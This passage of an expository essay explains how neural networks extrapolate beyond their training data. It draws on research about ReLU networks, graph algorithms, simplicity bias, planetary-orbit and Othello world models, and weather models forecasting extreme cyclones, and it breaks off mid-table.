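A feedforward network passes its input through one layer after another. If it has a single input and one hidden layer of ReLU units, each unit switches on or off at one point on the number line. The network's output is straight between these points, and beyond the last one it continues in a straight line forever. If such a network fits x² between −3 and 3 and continues past 3 with the curve's slope there, which is 6, it predicts 51 instead of 100 at x = 10, and 591 instead of 10,000 at x = 100.

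More data inside the range will not help a network outside it. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) fitted x² with networks of 12 hidden units, increasing the data from 5 to 150 evenly spaced points. The error fell from 0.399 to 0.052, but the number of bends the networks actually used rose only from 10 to 12. The extra data mostly determined where the bends went, and outside the range there are no data to place them.

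Every ReLU network has a finite number of straight pieces, so its output must become straight far enough from the data, whatever its weights are. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied how soon this happens using the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot and colleagues had introduced in 2018. When a network is extremely wide, training needs to change each weight only slightly to fit the data, and the output responds almost linearly to such small changes. Training then gives the same result as kernel regression, a method that predicts the answer for a new input from its similarity to each training input. The kernel is the formula for this similarity, and it measures roughly how much a small training step on one input would change the output for another. The architecture and the scale of the starting weights fix this formula before any data arrive. Many functions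 fit the training data, and the network's exact inductive bias is that gradient descent (the standard method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce the error) finds the one with the smallest norm, a measure of size that the kernel defines.

Their theorem describes the trained network along a ray from the origin. Let v be the ray's direction and t the distance travelled along it. As t grows, the network's slope between the points tv and (t + h)v approaches a constant, β, at a rate of O(1/t), so going ten times as far out cuts the bound on the remaining difference to a tenth. The theorem assumes a network with one infinitely wide hidden layer, random starting weights of a certain scale, squared error as the loss, and infinitely small training steps. β depends on the training data and the direction, so the slope far from the data can differ from one direction to another.

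The boundaries at which units switch roughly explain the rate. A straight path outwards crosses each boundary at most once. At distance t, the only boundaries it has yet to cross are nearly parallel to it, and when the weights are random, their share shrinks in proportion to 1/t.

Real networks are not infinitely wide, so Xu and colleagues also trained ordinary ones, with two or four layers, on quadratic, cosine, square-root and absolute-value functions. For each of more than 2,000 combinations of data and settings, they followed 5,000 random directions out of the training region and fitted a straight line to the predictions along each. In over 96% of cases the line explained more than 99% of the variation, so most networks' predictions became nearly linear almost as soon as the inputs left the training region. The networks failed to extrapolate the quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.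 With suitable settings they did extrapolate the sum of absolute values, which is straight along every ray from the origin.

The theorem covers only ReLU. In experiments with other activation functions, Xu and colleagues found that networks extrapolated well when the activation resembled the target. However, networks with quadratic units extrapolated a quadratic function with two layers but not with four, because the extra layers produce polynomials of higher degree. It is also risky to predict how a network will extrapolate from the shape of a single unit. A GELU, a smoothed relative of ReLU, goes flat on one side and rises in a straight line on the other, but Rocha and colleagues found that a GELU network diverged from its target on both sides.

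### When a straight line is the right answer

If the true function is linear, a straight-line continuation can be exactly right, provided the data determine the slope in every direction. Xu and colleagues prove that, under the same assumptions about training, the network converges on the true function everywhere as examples accumulate if the training distribution covers a connected region that meets every ray from the origin. With d inputs, 2d well-chosen examples are enough in principle, one in each direction along each of d perpendicular axes.

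Linear regression needs only d examples for the same task, because it assumes that the slope in one direction is the negative of the slope in the opposite direction. A ReLU network doesn't assume this, so it needs examples from both directions. When Xu and colleagues held one input constant, or let some inputs take only positive values, the errors outside the training region became much larger. Masses and prices are never negative, so raw data about them can easily leave some directions uncovered. A collection of photographs in which camels appear only in deserts can have the same problem, because it lacks some combinations of features.

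*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that the kernel stays fixed. It uses the path kernel, which adds up similarities throughout training, and predicts failure wherever a new input depends on features that the training data did not populate. Different parts of the same model can fail very differently under the same change of distribution. In one test, a network trained on handwritten digits recognised printed 0 to 5 and 8 fairly well, but did poorly on 6, 7 and 9.

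Rocha and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, arguing that a model generalises beyond its training distribution only if it computes a rule with the same structure as the process that generated the data. That seems too strong for predictions that only have to be roughly right. *Into the danger zone* (2026) points to growing evidence from scientific computing that trained networks often generalise much further than older guarantees imply, since those guarantees mostly cover small shifts between training and test distributions. It proves explicit rates at which the worst error outside the training region shrinks. How far out these rates apply depends on the target function's regularity, or roughly how smooth it is. A user therefore still needs some background knowledge about the function's smoothness beyond the data.

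### Shortest paths and the missing minimum

A network can extrapolate a function that is not linear if its builders put the nonlinear part into the architecture and leave only a linear step to learn. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the problem of finding the shortest route through a network of roads. Computer scientists represent the roads as a graph, in which nodes (the towns) are joined by edges (the roads), each with a length. The Bellman–Ford algorithm finds the distance from a starting town to every other town by repeating one update. In round k, the distance to town u becomes

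d_k(u) = min over neighbours v of [ d_{k−1}(v) + w(v, u) ],

where w(v, u) is the length of the road from v to u. Suppose a town has three neighbours that are 4, 7 and 2 km from the start, and the roads from them are 5, 1 and 8 km long. The three routes are 9, 8 and 10 km long, so the new distance is 8 km.

A graph neural network has a similar structure. Each node carries a list of numbers. In every round, a small feedforward network processes each neighbour's numbers together with the length of the connecting edge, and a fixed operation combines the results. This operation is usually addition, so the network has to produce 8 as the sum of three contributions. If a fourth neighbour offers a route of 20 km, the right answer is still 8, but the network must cancel the extra term in the sum. The small network can learn curves that do this for the road lengths and graph sizes seen in training.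 Outside that range, the curves become straight lines and the cancellation fails. If the fixed operation is a minimum, the small network only has to add two numbers, which is a linear function.

Xu and colleagues trained both kinds on 10,000 graphs with 20 to 40 nodes and edge lengths between 1 and 5. The test graphs had 50 to 70 nodes, and in some tests the edge lengths went up to 10. The network with the minimum built in extrapolated well, but the summing network did not. The two differed much less on graphs like those in training. Errors were larger after training on very sparse or very dense graphs. For the simpler task of finding the largest number of edges at any node, Xu and colleagues proved that summing networks cannot extrapolate well, but that a network that takes a maximum at the end can if its training graphs are varied enough.

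Veličković, Ying and colleagues (2019) had already reported a similar pattern in *Neural Execution of Graph Algorithms*. Of the networks they trained on 20-node graphs, only the one that combined information from neighbouring nodes by taking a maximum still estimated intermediate distances reasonably well on 100-node graphs.

Building the right operation into a network does not guarantee that training finds the algorithm. Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* that a preference for few non-zero weights can provide this guarantee. Their network has the minimum operation built in, and its loss is the error plus a penalty for every non-zero weight. If this loss comes close enough to its lowest possible value on a small set of tiny graphs, the network's distances after K rounds are nearly right on graphs of any size,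 with a relative error at most proportional to the remaining gap in the loss. The proof shows that fitting the tiny graphs takes at least a certain number of non-zero weights, and that Bellman–Ford fits them perfectly with exactly that number. Any network close to the optimum must therefore have the same sparse structure, and the training graphs then force its few remaining weights close to the values that Bellman–Ford needs.

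Nerem and colleagues penalised the total size of the weights instead of their number, because gradient descent can handle total size more easily. They trained two networks to carry out two rounds of Bellman–Ford and tested them on much larger random graphs. Both networks take a minimum, and they differ only in the penalty. To carry out six rounds, each network ran three times in a row. The table gives average relative errors.

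| Nodes in test graph | Two rounds, no penalty | Two rounds, penalty | Six rounds, no penalty | Six rounds, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 0.2% |
| 500 | 2.4% | 0.4% | 8.8% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 1.8% | 0.4% | 9.5% | 0.4% |

With the minimum alone, the error stayed near 2% at every size, but it grew several times larger when the network had to build on its own output. With the penalty added, it hardly grew. The experiments are useful because they change which functions training tends to select while leaving the available functions the same. They are not needed to solve the problem itself, since anyone who knows that the answer is Bellman–Ford can run it directly.

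The nonlinear part can also go into the inputs, as it did with sine and cosine. Xu and colleagues trained a graph network to predict the motion of bodies under gravity, and it extrapolated poorly to new masses and distances. They then added to its inputs the combination of mass and distance that appears in the law of gravity, calculated for each pair of bodies. This added no new information, but it left only linear steps to learn, and the extrapolation improved.

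### A preference for simple functions

Far from its training data, a ReLU network extrapolates in straight lines. A second default affects predictions on inputs similar to the training data, where many functions also fit. Goldblum and colleagues found that networks tend to learn the simpler ones.

Researchers can measure this preference on functions with a few yes/no inputs, as in the oats example. Seven such inputs allow 128 combinations and therefore 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) studies a seven-input network with two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units. Valle-Pérez and colleagues set the network's weights at random and recorded which function it computed, without any training. They wrote each function as a string of 128 zeros and ones and measured its Lempel–Ziv complexity,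 which roughly counts the new patterns found when reading the string from left to right. All the functions that came up with high probability had low complexity.

Some functions recur among networks with random weights because vastly more settings of the weights produce them. For example, a network outputs "yes" for every input whenever one large constant outweighs the other terms, while an irregular pattern requires many weights to have precise values. If every function were equally likely, even a hundred million random networks would almost certainly all compute different functions.

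The early experiments could not show that this preference made trained networks generalise, because nobody could change it while leaving the rest of the network alone. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, found a way to do so in networks with tanh units, where larger random starting weights weaken the preference. They trained these networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any training set of that size perfectly, and a learner that picked one of them at random did no better than chance on the test inputs. Networks with small starting weights did well on simple targets. Networks with starting weights eight times as large also fitted the training inputs perfectly but did much worse on the test inputs. Both kinds did badly on very complex targets.

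Mingard and colleagues estimate that even the weaker preference made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. This was not enough to offset the much larger number of complex functions. Each extra bit of complexity roughly doubles the number of functions, so the probability of each one has to halve to keep the total for that level from growing. With small starting weights, it falls about that fast, and every level of complexity gets a similar share of the probability. With large starting weights, it falls more slowly, so complex functions get most of the probability.

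The preference appears in untrained networks, so gradient descent is probably not its main source. Mingard and colleagues also predicted what trained networks would learn by multiplying the probabilities from random networks by how well functions of each complexity fit the data. The predictions matched the main trends. The experiment also shows how much can depend on the scale of the starting weights, which few people would think of as an assumption. Changing that scale changes the network's Bayesian prior, and the training error would not reveal the change.

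Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, asked whether the usual strength of this preference for simplicity suits every task. They searched for better activation functions using two nested loops. The inner loop trained a network with a fixed activation, and the outer loop adjusted its shape to improve accuracy on held-out data. The shape was a chain of about 50 adjustable points, so it could be smooth, jagged or wavy. To measure a trained network's complexity, they moved in a straight line from one training example to another and added up how much the output rose and fell along the way.

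For classifying images, the search found almost nothing better than ReLU. When it started from ReLU, it arrived at a curve very like GELU, which researchers had already adopted by trial and error. The results were different elsewhere:

- Tables of data. On 16 standard datasets, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, and the learned activations closed the gap. A small change in a table, such as from Sunday to Monday, can change the answer abruptly, which a preference for smooth, simple functions makes harder to learn.
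- Numbers instead of categories. When networks had to output a digit's value as a number, instead of choosing among ten classes, they did worse with ReLU, and more complex learned functions recovered some of the loss.
- Arithmetic on small sets of whole numbers. Across 22 tasks, a single learned activation reached an average accuracy of 61.5%, compared with 19.9% for ReLU.
- Images with two clues. Each training image combined a handwritten digit with a small photograph, and either was enough to determine the label. The ReLU network used only the digit and scored no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. Learned activations could shift its reliance towards either one.

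The last result involves the same kind of ambiguity that leads agents to learn shortcuts. When two clues are equally good, the network's choice between them can depend on the shape of its activation function, which has nothing to do with photographs or digits. These experiments used small, simple networks and let the search adapt each activation to the task, so they do not establish a better default. Teney and colleagues note that researchers settled on the current default largely by improving performance on images, and people now routinely apply it to tables of hospital or bank records.

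Besides activation functions, Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018) count dropout (switching off random units during training), normalisation and altered copies of the training data as inductive biases in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*. Every training script has some setting for most of these.

### Does scale make built-in structure unnecessary?

Builders may be able to improve on the defaults by adding what they know. The best-known objection to doing so is *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Ebtekar and colleagues quote its claim that "building in how we think we think does not work in the long run". Sutton argues that hand-built knowledge helps at first, but general methods that can use more data and computing power eventually overtake it.

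Protein research seems to provide an example. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, had geometric constraints in its architecture. One of them, called equivariance, ensured that rotating the starting coordinates rotated the predicted structure in the same way. AlphaFold 3 (2024) dropped this constraint and still performed very well. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) cites it among several successes that have led researchers to favour larger, simpler networks. Equivariant networks also need specialised operations that are slow and hard to scale up.

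Direct comparisons suggest the opposite, at least for physical problems. In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict how rigid bodies interact, some with built-in symmetry (equivariant models) and some without. The equivariant models needed less data. The others could match this data efficiency if they trained for long enough on rotated copies of the examples, which supply the same assumption through the data. But the equivariant models performed better at every compute budget tested. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry*, which studied networks that predict the forces between atoms, found that the advantage grew with scale.

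These results are compatible with AlphaFold 3, which shows that a very good model can do without the constraint but doesn't show that dropping it saves computation. They are also compatible with much of Sutton's essay. He warns against building in our ideas of how thinking works, whereas the laws of physics are the same in every orientation. The case for built-in structure is weaker for language and ordinary photographs, which have few symmetries that are both exact and useful.

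Building the correct symmetry into a model does not ensure that its other parts extrapolate well. Rocha and colleagues propose that each prediction is limited by every fitted component it passes through. An equivariant network handles a new orientation exactly, but if an ordinary network inside it has learned how force depends on distance, it will still extrapolate badly to new distances. They add that all the known remedies of this kind work only because a person supplied the right structure in advance, which they think limits what scale alone can achieve.

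In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) proposes what he calls soft biases as a middle way. They work like the penalties that Goldblum and colleagues recommend. For example, a builder could penalise a network for departing from a symmetry instead of making departures impossible. If the symmetry holds only approximately, the network can then still learn the departures from the data. Wilson considers hard restrictions unnecessary and arguably undesirable, and he regards even the size of modern networks as a source of soft bias.

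*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) argues from research on language that a large network's soft constraints, its preferences among the hypotheses it can represent, matter more than the hard limits on what it can represent. It cites experiments in which language models learned English more easily than every tested variant with rules that no human language has. Nobody had built a grammar into the models, but their default bias happened to suit language, partly because it favoured relations between nearby words.

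Ebtekar and colleagues point out that a universal class with soft preferences avoids underfitting but can still overfit if the preferences do not suit the problem. Extrapolation makes this worse because plentiful data can correct a mistaken preference only inside the training region. Outside it, a soft preference can determine the answer as completely as a hard rule would.

Whether a builder should accept a hard constraint therefore depends largely on the conditions in which people will use the predictions. *Modeling Shipping Emissions* (2026) compared models for estimating what ships would emit under different policies. Pure machine learning models did well in conditions like those in their training data but failed outside them. Models constrained by engineering theory were biased in familiar conditions but generally transferred better to new ones. A constrained model is probably safer for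 a regulator who wants to predict what would happen if ships changed speed, because the records may barely cover those conditions.

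## A planetary model that predicts orbits but not gravity

People who adapt a foundation model often give it familiar inputs and ask a new question about them. Whether pretraining helps then depends on what the model learned to compute from those inputs, which can't be determined from its accuracy on the old question alone. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined this problem in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* using planets, whose positions can be predicted in two different ways. In the seventeenth century, Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, which is enough to work out where it will be next year. Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of force that also explains tides and falling stones. A model trained on a record of positions could learn either method.

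### Accurate orbits and meaningless forces

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at regular intervals. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million kilometres wide, and treated the bins as tokens, the discrete symbols that a transformer processes. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 20 billion of these tokens to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions (R² above 0.9999). Even a hundred steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from repeating the last known position.

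By Newton's law, the force between a planet of mass m₁ and a star of mass m₂ at distance r is

F = G · m₁m₂ / r²,

where G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer to output this force for the planets of our own solar system, and gave it the correct answer at 1% of the points. Its answers for the other points were poor. They also fine-tuned it to output the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and applied symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to its predictions. They did this for five random samples of test points, which they call galaxies, and got five different formulas. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) and another to sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Three of the five did not contain the distance at all.

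For comparison, the researchers built an "oracle" that was given the true masses, velocities and relative positions, and predicted by looking up the two most similar training cases. Symbolic regression on its predictions found Newton's law in all five samples, so a model with the right information could do the task.

All five formulas describe the same fine-tuned transformer, so they are better evidence that its predictions follow no short law than that it contains five laws. The comparison with the oracle is uneven because the oracle received the planets' masses directly. In the simulation the planets do not pull on one another and the star barely moves, so a planet's path reveals almost nothing about its own mass. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two true forces from every test system in the fine-tuning data. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of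 similar mass, whose motions do reveal the masses, and symbolic regression still gave a wrong law, m₁/eʳ. In the test on our own solar system, they scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which cancels the masses. The transformer failed there too, so missing information about mass cannot explain the whole result.

### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one quantity that depends on the state of a solar system. To test for a general preference, Vafa and colleagues developed the inductive bias probe, which examines how a model generalises from many small datasets. It needs a proposed "world model", meaning a rule φ that assigns a true state to every input. In a board game, the input could be a list of moves and the state the resulting board. When there are finitely many states and yes/no outputs, the probe works as follows:

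1. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1, and build a small dataset D of inputs with the labels of their states. Repeat this to get 100 datasets of 100 examples.
2. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on each dataset. Call the resulting predictor m_D.
3. Collect every copy's predictions on the same held-out inputs.
4. Compare the predictions for pairs of inputs X and X′, some in the same state and some in different states.

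Two measures summarise the comparison:

R-IB = E[ 1(m_D(X) = m_D(X′)) | φ(X) = φ(X′) ]

D-IB = 1 − E[ 1(m_D(X) = m_D(X′)) | φ(X) ≠ φ(X′) ]

Here 1(…) is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over datasets and pairs. R-IB, the inductive bias towards respecting state, is the share of same-state pairs that get the same prediction. D-IB, the inductive bias towards distinguishing state, is the share of different-state pairs that get different predictions.

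Suppose move sequences 1 and 2 lead to board A, and sequences 3 and 4 lead to board B. Sequences 1 and 3 end with the same move, and so do 2 and 4. Each dataset contains only sequences 1 and 4, and the two boards can be labelled in four ways. The table lists the predictions of three learners for sequences 1 to 4, in order.

| Learner | A=0, B=0 | A=0, B=1 | A=1, B=0 | A=1, B=1 | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
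| Goes by the board | 0000 | 0011 | 1100 | 1111 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Goes by the last move | 0000 | 0101 | 1010 | 1111 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Always answers 1 | 1111 | 1111 | 1111 | 1111 | 1 | 0 |

The learner that goes by the board and the learner that goes by the last move both fit every label they receive, and they differ only in their predictions for sequences 2 and 3. The constant predictor treats all inputs alike, so it gets a perfect R-IB for inputs in the same state but a D-IB of zero for inputs in different states. The probe therefore needs both measures. The learner that goes by the board gets a D-IB of only 0.5, since random labelling gives the two boards the same label half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale their published scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

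The state of a solar system consists of continuous quantities, so the orbit experiment used a more general version of the test. The synthetic outputs were linear functions of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The experimenters measured how closely the answers for two inputs matched across the fine-tuned copies, rather than counting identical answers, and compared these similarities with the oracle's. The transformer's similarities did not follow the oracle's. It made similar predictions for some orbits in very different states, and different predictions for some in nearly the same state.

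### Othello boards with the same legal moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing pieces on an 8×8 board, and the moves so far determine the state of the board. Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of sequence model to predict the next move from records of 20 million games. Each model's top prediction was a legal move more than 99% of the time. In the probe, the transformer scored 0.70 on R-IB and 0.62 on D-IB, while the same transformer without pretraining scored 0.71 and 0.84. Pretraining on Othello therefore did not make the transformer treat identical boards more alike, and it made the transformer more likely to treat different boards as the same.

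Vafa and colleagues divided the pairs of different boards by whether both boards allowed the same legal moves, to find out which boards the transformer merged. Its D-IB was 0.46 for pairs with the same legal moves and 0.63 for the rest, and the other four models also scored lower on pairs with the same legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to output the whole board, it often got some squares wrong, but the incorrect board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real one.

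This grouping is a default bias that comes from the training objective, because two boards with the same legal moves call for the same next-move prediction, however much they differ later. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) attributes the bias to the part of the training signal that comes directly from the next move, which favours features relevant to that move. The rest of the board is still useful for later moves, and the paper argues that training can preserve it indirectly, for instance because computing something early helps with later predictions.

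Other evidence suggests that such models do represent the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises several studies of a smaller Othello transformer, in which researchers could read the board from the model's internal activations with linear formulas and change its moves by altering those activations. But *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) found that, in models trained on board-game moves, the readable board and the move prediction relied on almost independent parts of the internal representation. Training a model to make the board more readable barely improved the legality of its moves. So a model does not always use the board that researchers can read from it, and models may differ in this.

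Neither kind of evidence shows whether a model fine-tuned on a new task will use the board. Vafa and colleagues tested this directly with tasks such as deciding which colour has more pieces. Pretraining raised the transformer's accuracy on that task from 75% to 96%, so it had learned a good deal about the board that was useful for other tasks. The low probe scores therefore show only that its inductive bias does not follow the board consistently.

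### A network with Newton's laws of motion built in

Three years earlier, a different kind of model had recovered the law of gravitation from real data. Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, used 30 years of NASA data on 31 bodies: the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. Their graph network has one node per body and computes the acceleration of body i as

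aᵢ = (sum of Fᵢⱼ over all other bodies j) / mᵢ, with Fⱼᵢ = −Fᵢⱼ.

The division by mᵢ comes from Newton's second law of motion, and the minus sign comes from his third. The model had to learn the masses and the function F. A small neural network computed F from two bodies' masses and the displacement between them, while training adjusted one number per body to serve as its mass. The experimenters randomly rotated the data during training so that the network would not favour any direction in space.

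After training, the researchers applied symbolic regression to the small network alone. The best of more than 100 million candidate formulas had the form of Newton's law of gravitation. The masses the network had learned were off by 9.1% on average. When they replaced the small network with the formula and fitted the masses again, the error fell to 1.6%. The formula also predicted orbits more accurately than the network it replaced.

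Some masses remained hard to estimate. A body's own mass cancels out of its own acceleration, so it can be inferred only from the body's pull on other bodies. The estimate for Venus, which has no moon, was poor because the built-in laws could not supply the information missing from the observations.

Lemos and colleagues write that the discovery was possible only because of the inductive biases, particularly the two laws of motion and spherical symmetry. They also gave the network the logarithm of each distance, the same step that turns Kepler's law for exoplanets into a straight line. The network still had to learn how force depends on mass and distance, but the transformer also had to learn that forces were involved at all. The two experiments differ in too many ways to credit the architecture alone. For example, Lemos and colleagues trained their network on accelerations, which are much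 closer to forces than the positions used to train the transformer.

### Smoother coordinates and a shorter context

Newton's laws of motion are strong assumptions to build in. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for weaker ones that would lead an ordinary transformer to compute forces. They first examined the bins. A transformer represents each token by a list of numbers that starts out random, so neighbouring bins are at first no more alike than bins at opposite edges of a solar system. The model has to learn the order of all 7,000 during training. In the transformer that Vafa and colleagues had released, the best linear formula recovered the coordinates from these lists with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. A model that represents distances inaccurately will have difficulty computing a force that depends on them.

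In small experiments with sine waves, the quality of this map depended on the number of bins V and the number of training tokens D roughly as

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15.

Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. At larger scale, adding data helped less and less, but reducing the bins to 128 helped greatly.

Supplying the coordinates as plain numbers removes the need for a map, but small errors then build up when a model continues an orbit from its own predictions, and the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Liu and colleagues largely solved this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the transformer learned to cope with slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, plain numbers gave more accurate orbits than bins at every data size tested, but without noise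 they could do worse than bins when data were plentiful. This may be why Vafa and colleagues, who tried both formats, found that bins worked better. They recorded their choice of bins, but they made it to predict positions, and it probably also made forces harder to learn.

Even with these changes, the transformer fitted ellipses. When it could see 100 past positions, linear formulas recovered the dimensions of the ellipse from its activations with an R² of about 0.998, and the force with about 0.9. When Liu and colleagues let it see only the last two positions, the pattern reversed, with about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. Newtonian mechanics explains why two positions can be enough. For a short time step Δt,

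next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (Δt)² × acceleration,

and the acceleration depends only on where the planet is now. Two points are too few to determine the ellipse as a curve, so a transformer restricted to them has good reason to compute the acceleration instead.

Liu and colleagues call these assumptions minimal. That is fair for the general idea that the future depends on the recent past, but choosing exactly two positions takes some knowledge of Newton's laws. Two positions are also enough only because every star in their data has the same mass. In the simulations by Vafa and colleagues, stars range from half to five times the mass of the Sun, and a star's mass cannot be determined from two positions of its planet.

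Transformers with longer contexts still predicted positions more accurately. Choosing the context length by accuracy would therefore select the transformer that fits ellipses, much as cross-validation sometimes selected polynomials over the sine wave. Liu and colleagues speculate that a model based on forces would perform better in situations unlike its training data. Their evidence is that force can be read from the activations. As with Othello, this does not establish that the model would use force when fine-tuned on a new task.

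In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the bins and the long context but changed what the transformer learned. One variant was also trained to output each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. Over five training runs, this reduced the average squared error of the predicted positions from 0.86 to 0.14, although the extra output was not used to generate the orbits. A control trained to output a non-conserved quantity averaged 2.02, but the angular momentum variant had the lower error in only three of the five runs, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from conservation.

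Christou and colleagues then fine-tuned their models on 25 forces per orbit and scored each predicted force by the cosine of the angle between its direction and the true one, which is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are at right angles. The plain transformer scored 0.34. The best variant scored 0.54, equivalent to a constant error of 57 degrees. It recorded positions relative to the star and had an extra training objective about how its internal representation of a planet changes from one step to the next. The force points straight at the star whatever the masses are, so unknown masses cannot explain these errors. A different variant, which took account of the distances and relative motions between bodies, predicted ordinary orbits best. The force results come from a single pretraining run of each model, but they suggest that making a transformer better at predicting orbits only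 partly improves its force predictions.

### How far the results extend to large general models

Vafa and colleagues could not fine-tune commercial language models, and running the full probe on them would have been expensive, so they ran a small test on three models from the first half of 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions from each of five simulated orbits, along with the size of the force at ten of them. The prompt explained that a planet was orbiting a sun but did not identify the numbers as forces. Most of the models' predictions of the force at the remaining positions were poor. These models had trained on large amounts of text about physics, so having a law in the training data does not guarantee that a model will apply it to unlabelled numbers. The test is too small to establish much more, and it does not show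 how well the models would have done if the prompt had named the quantity.

The orbit experiment shows that a model trained on a very large dataset can predict almost perfectly without a consistent bias towards the quantities that generated the data. It does not show that training on prediction always has this result. Vafa and colleagues ran the full probe only on models they had trained from scratch on a single domain, and Liu and colleagues obtained a clear representation of force by changing the inputs and the context.

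The probe's scores also depend on the fine-tuning. When the experimenters increased the number of fine-tuning examples on Othello from 10 to 500, the transformer's R-IB fell from 0.86 to 0.58 and its D-IB rose from 0.36 to 0.85. Scores are therefore comparable only between models fine-tuned in the same way, and a low score may partly reflect the fine-tuning method rather than the pretraining.

The probe also requires someone to specify the true state in advance, which Vafa and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. This is easy for planets and board games, but for the behaviour of proteins or untested drugs, the true state is often what scientists hope a model will help them find. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, one of the researchers argues that good results where the truth is known would justify more confidence where it is not. That seems reasonable if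 the known cases are similar enough to the unknown ones, but the probe cannot check whether they are.

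## Weather models and storms stronger than any in their training data

Researchers can test a weather forecast without specifying the true state in advance, because they can compare the forecast with the real weather within days. They can therefore check how a model performed when a storm or heatwave was more extreme than anything in its training data.

### Equations or past weather

Numerical weather prediction starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state at points on a global grid. A supercomputer solves equations for fluid motion and heat transfer to calculate the state a short time later, and repeats this until it reaches the forecast date. Clouds and small eddies fit between the grid points, so modellers add approximate formulas, called parametrisations, for their average effect. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a leading numerical system,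 the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS). The IFS produces a detailed single forecast, HRES, and an ensemble of about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states, whose spread indicates how uncertain the outlook is.

A learned weather model has a neural network in place of the equations. The model introduced in *FourCastNet* (2022) takes the state of the atmosphere x(t), described by 20 variables across a global grid, and outputs the state six hours later:

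x(t + 6 hours) = M(x(t), θ),

where θ stands for the network's weights. For a five-day forecast, the network runs 20 times, each time on its own last output. Google DeepMind's GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather use different architectures but also step forward from one state to the next. All three learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF makes by combining observations with a numerical model. Most learned models train on the years since 1979. Once trained, they run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than numerical ones.

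Numerical forecasters assume that their equations hold in conditions nobody has recorded. This assumption is safe for the laws of motion but weaker for the parametrisations. People who build learned models make no explicit assumption about such conditions. Past weather cannot show how a storm stronger than any on record would develop, so a learned model's architecture and training determine by default what it forecasts for one. The FourCastNet paper recognised this danger and called for more rigorous studies before anyone treated deep learning as a mature way to forecast hurricanes.

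### Training without strong cyclones

A tropical cyclone is a rotating storm that draws its energy from heat released over warm oceans. Strong ones are called hurricanes or typhoons, depending on the region. Meteorologists rank hurricanes from Category 1 to Category 5, and lower central pressure generally means a stronger storm. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether the weather model FourCastNet could learn about the strongest cyclones from weaker ones. A gray swan is an extreme event that is physically possible but absent from the record. They created artificial gray swans by deleting strong storms from the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015.

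They used two thresholds for central pressure in ERA5. A pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) corresponds roughly to Category 3 and above, and one that stays below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours corresponds roughly to Category 5. Real storms in these categories have lower pressures than ERA5 shows, because its coarse grid blurs them.

| Training data | What the researchers removed | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
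|---|---|---|
| Full | nothing | strong intensification, somewhat underestimated |
| Random | 25% of the data, sparing all strong cyclones | about the same as Full |
| No strong cyclones | the 25% of the data with pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics | intensification stalls at about 980 hPa |
| No strong Pacific cyclones | data with such pressures in the tropical western Pacific | many western Pacific storms well below 970 hPa |
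| No strong Atlantic cyclones | data with such pressures in the tropical North Atlantic | many North Atlantic storms well below 970 hPa |

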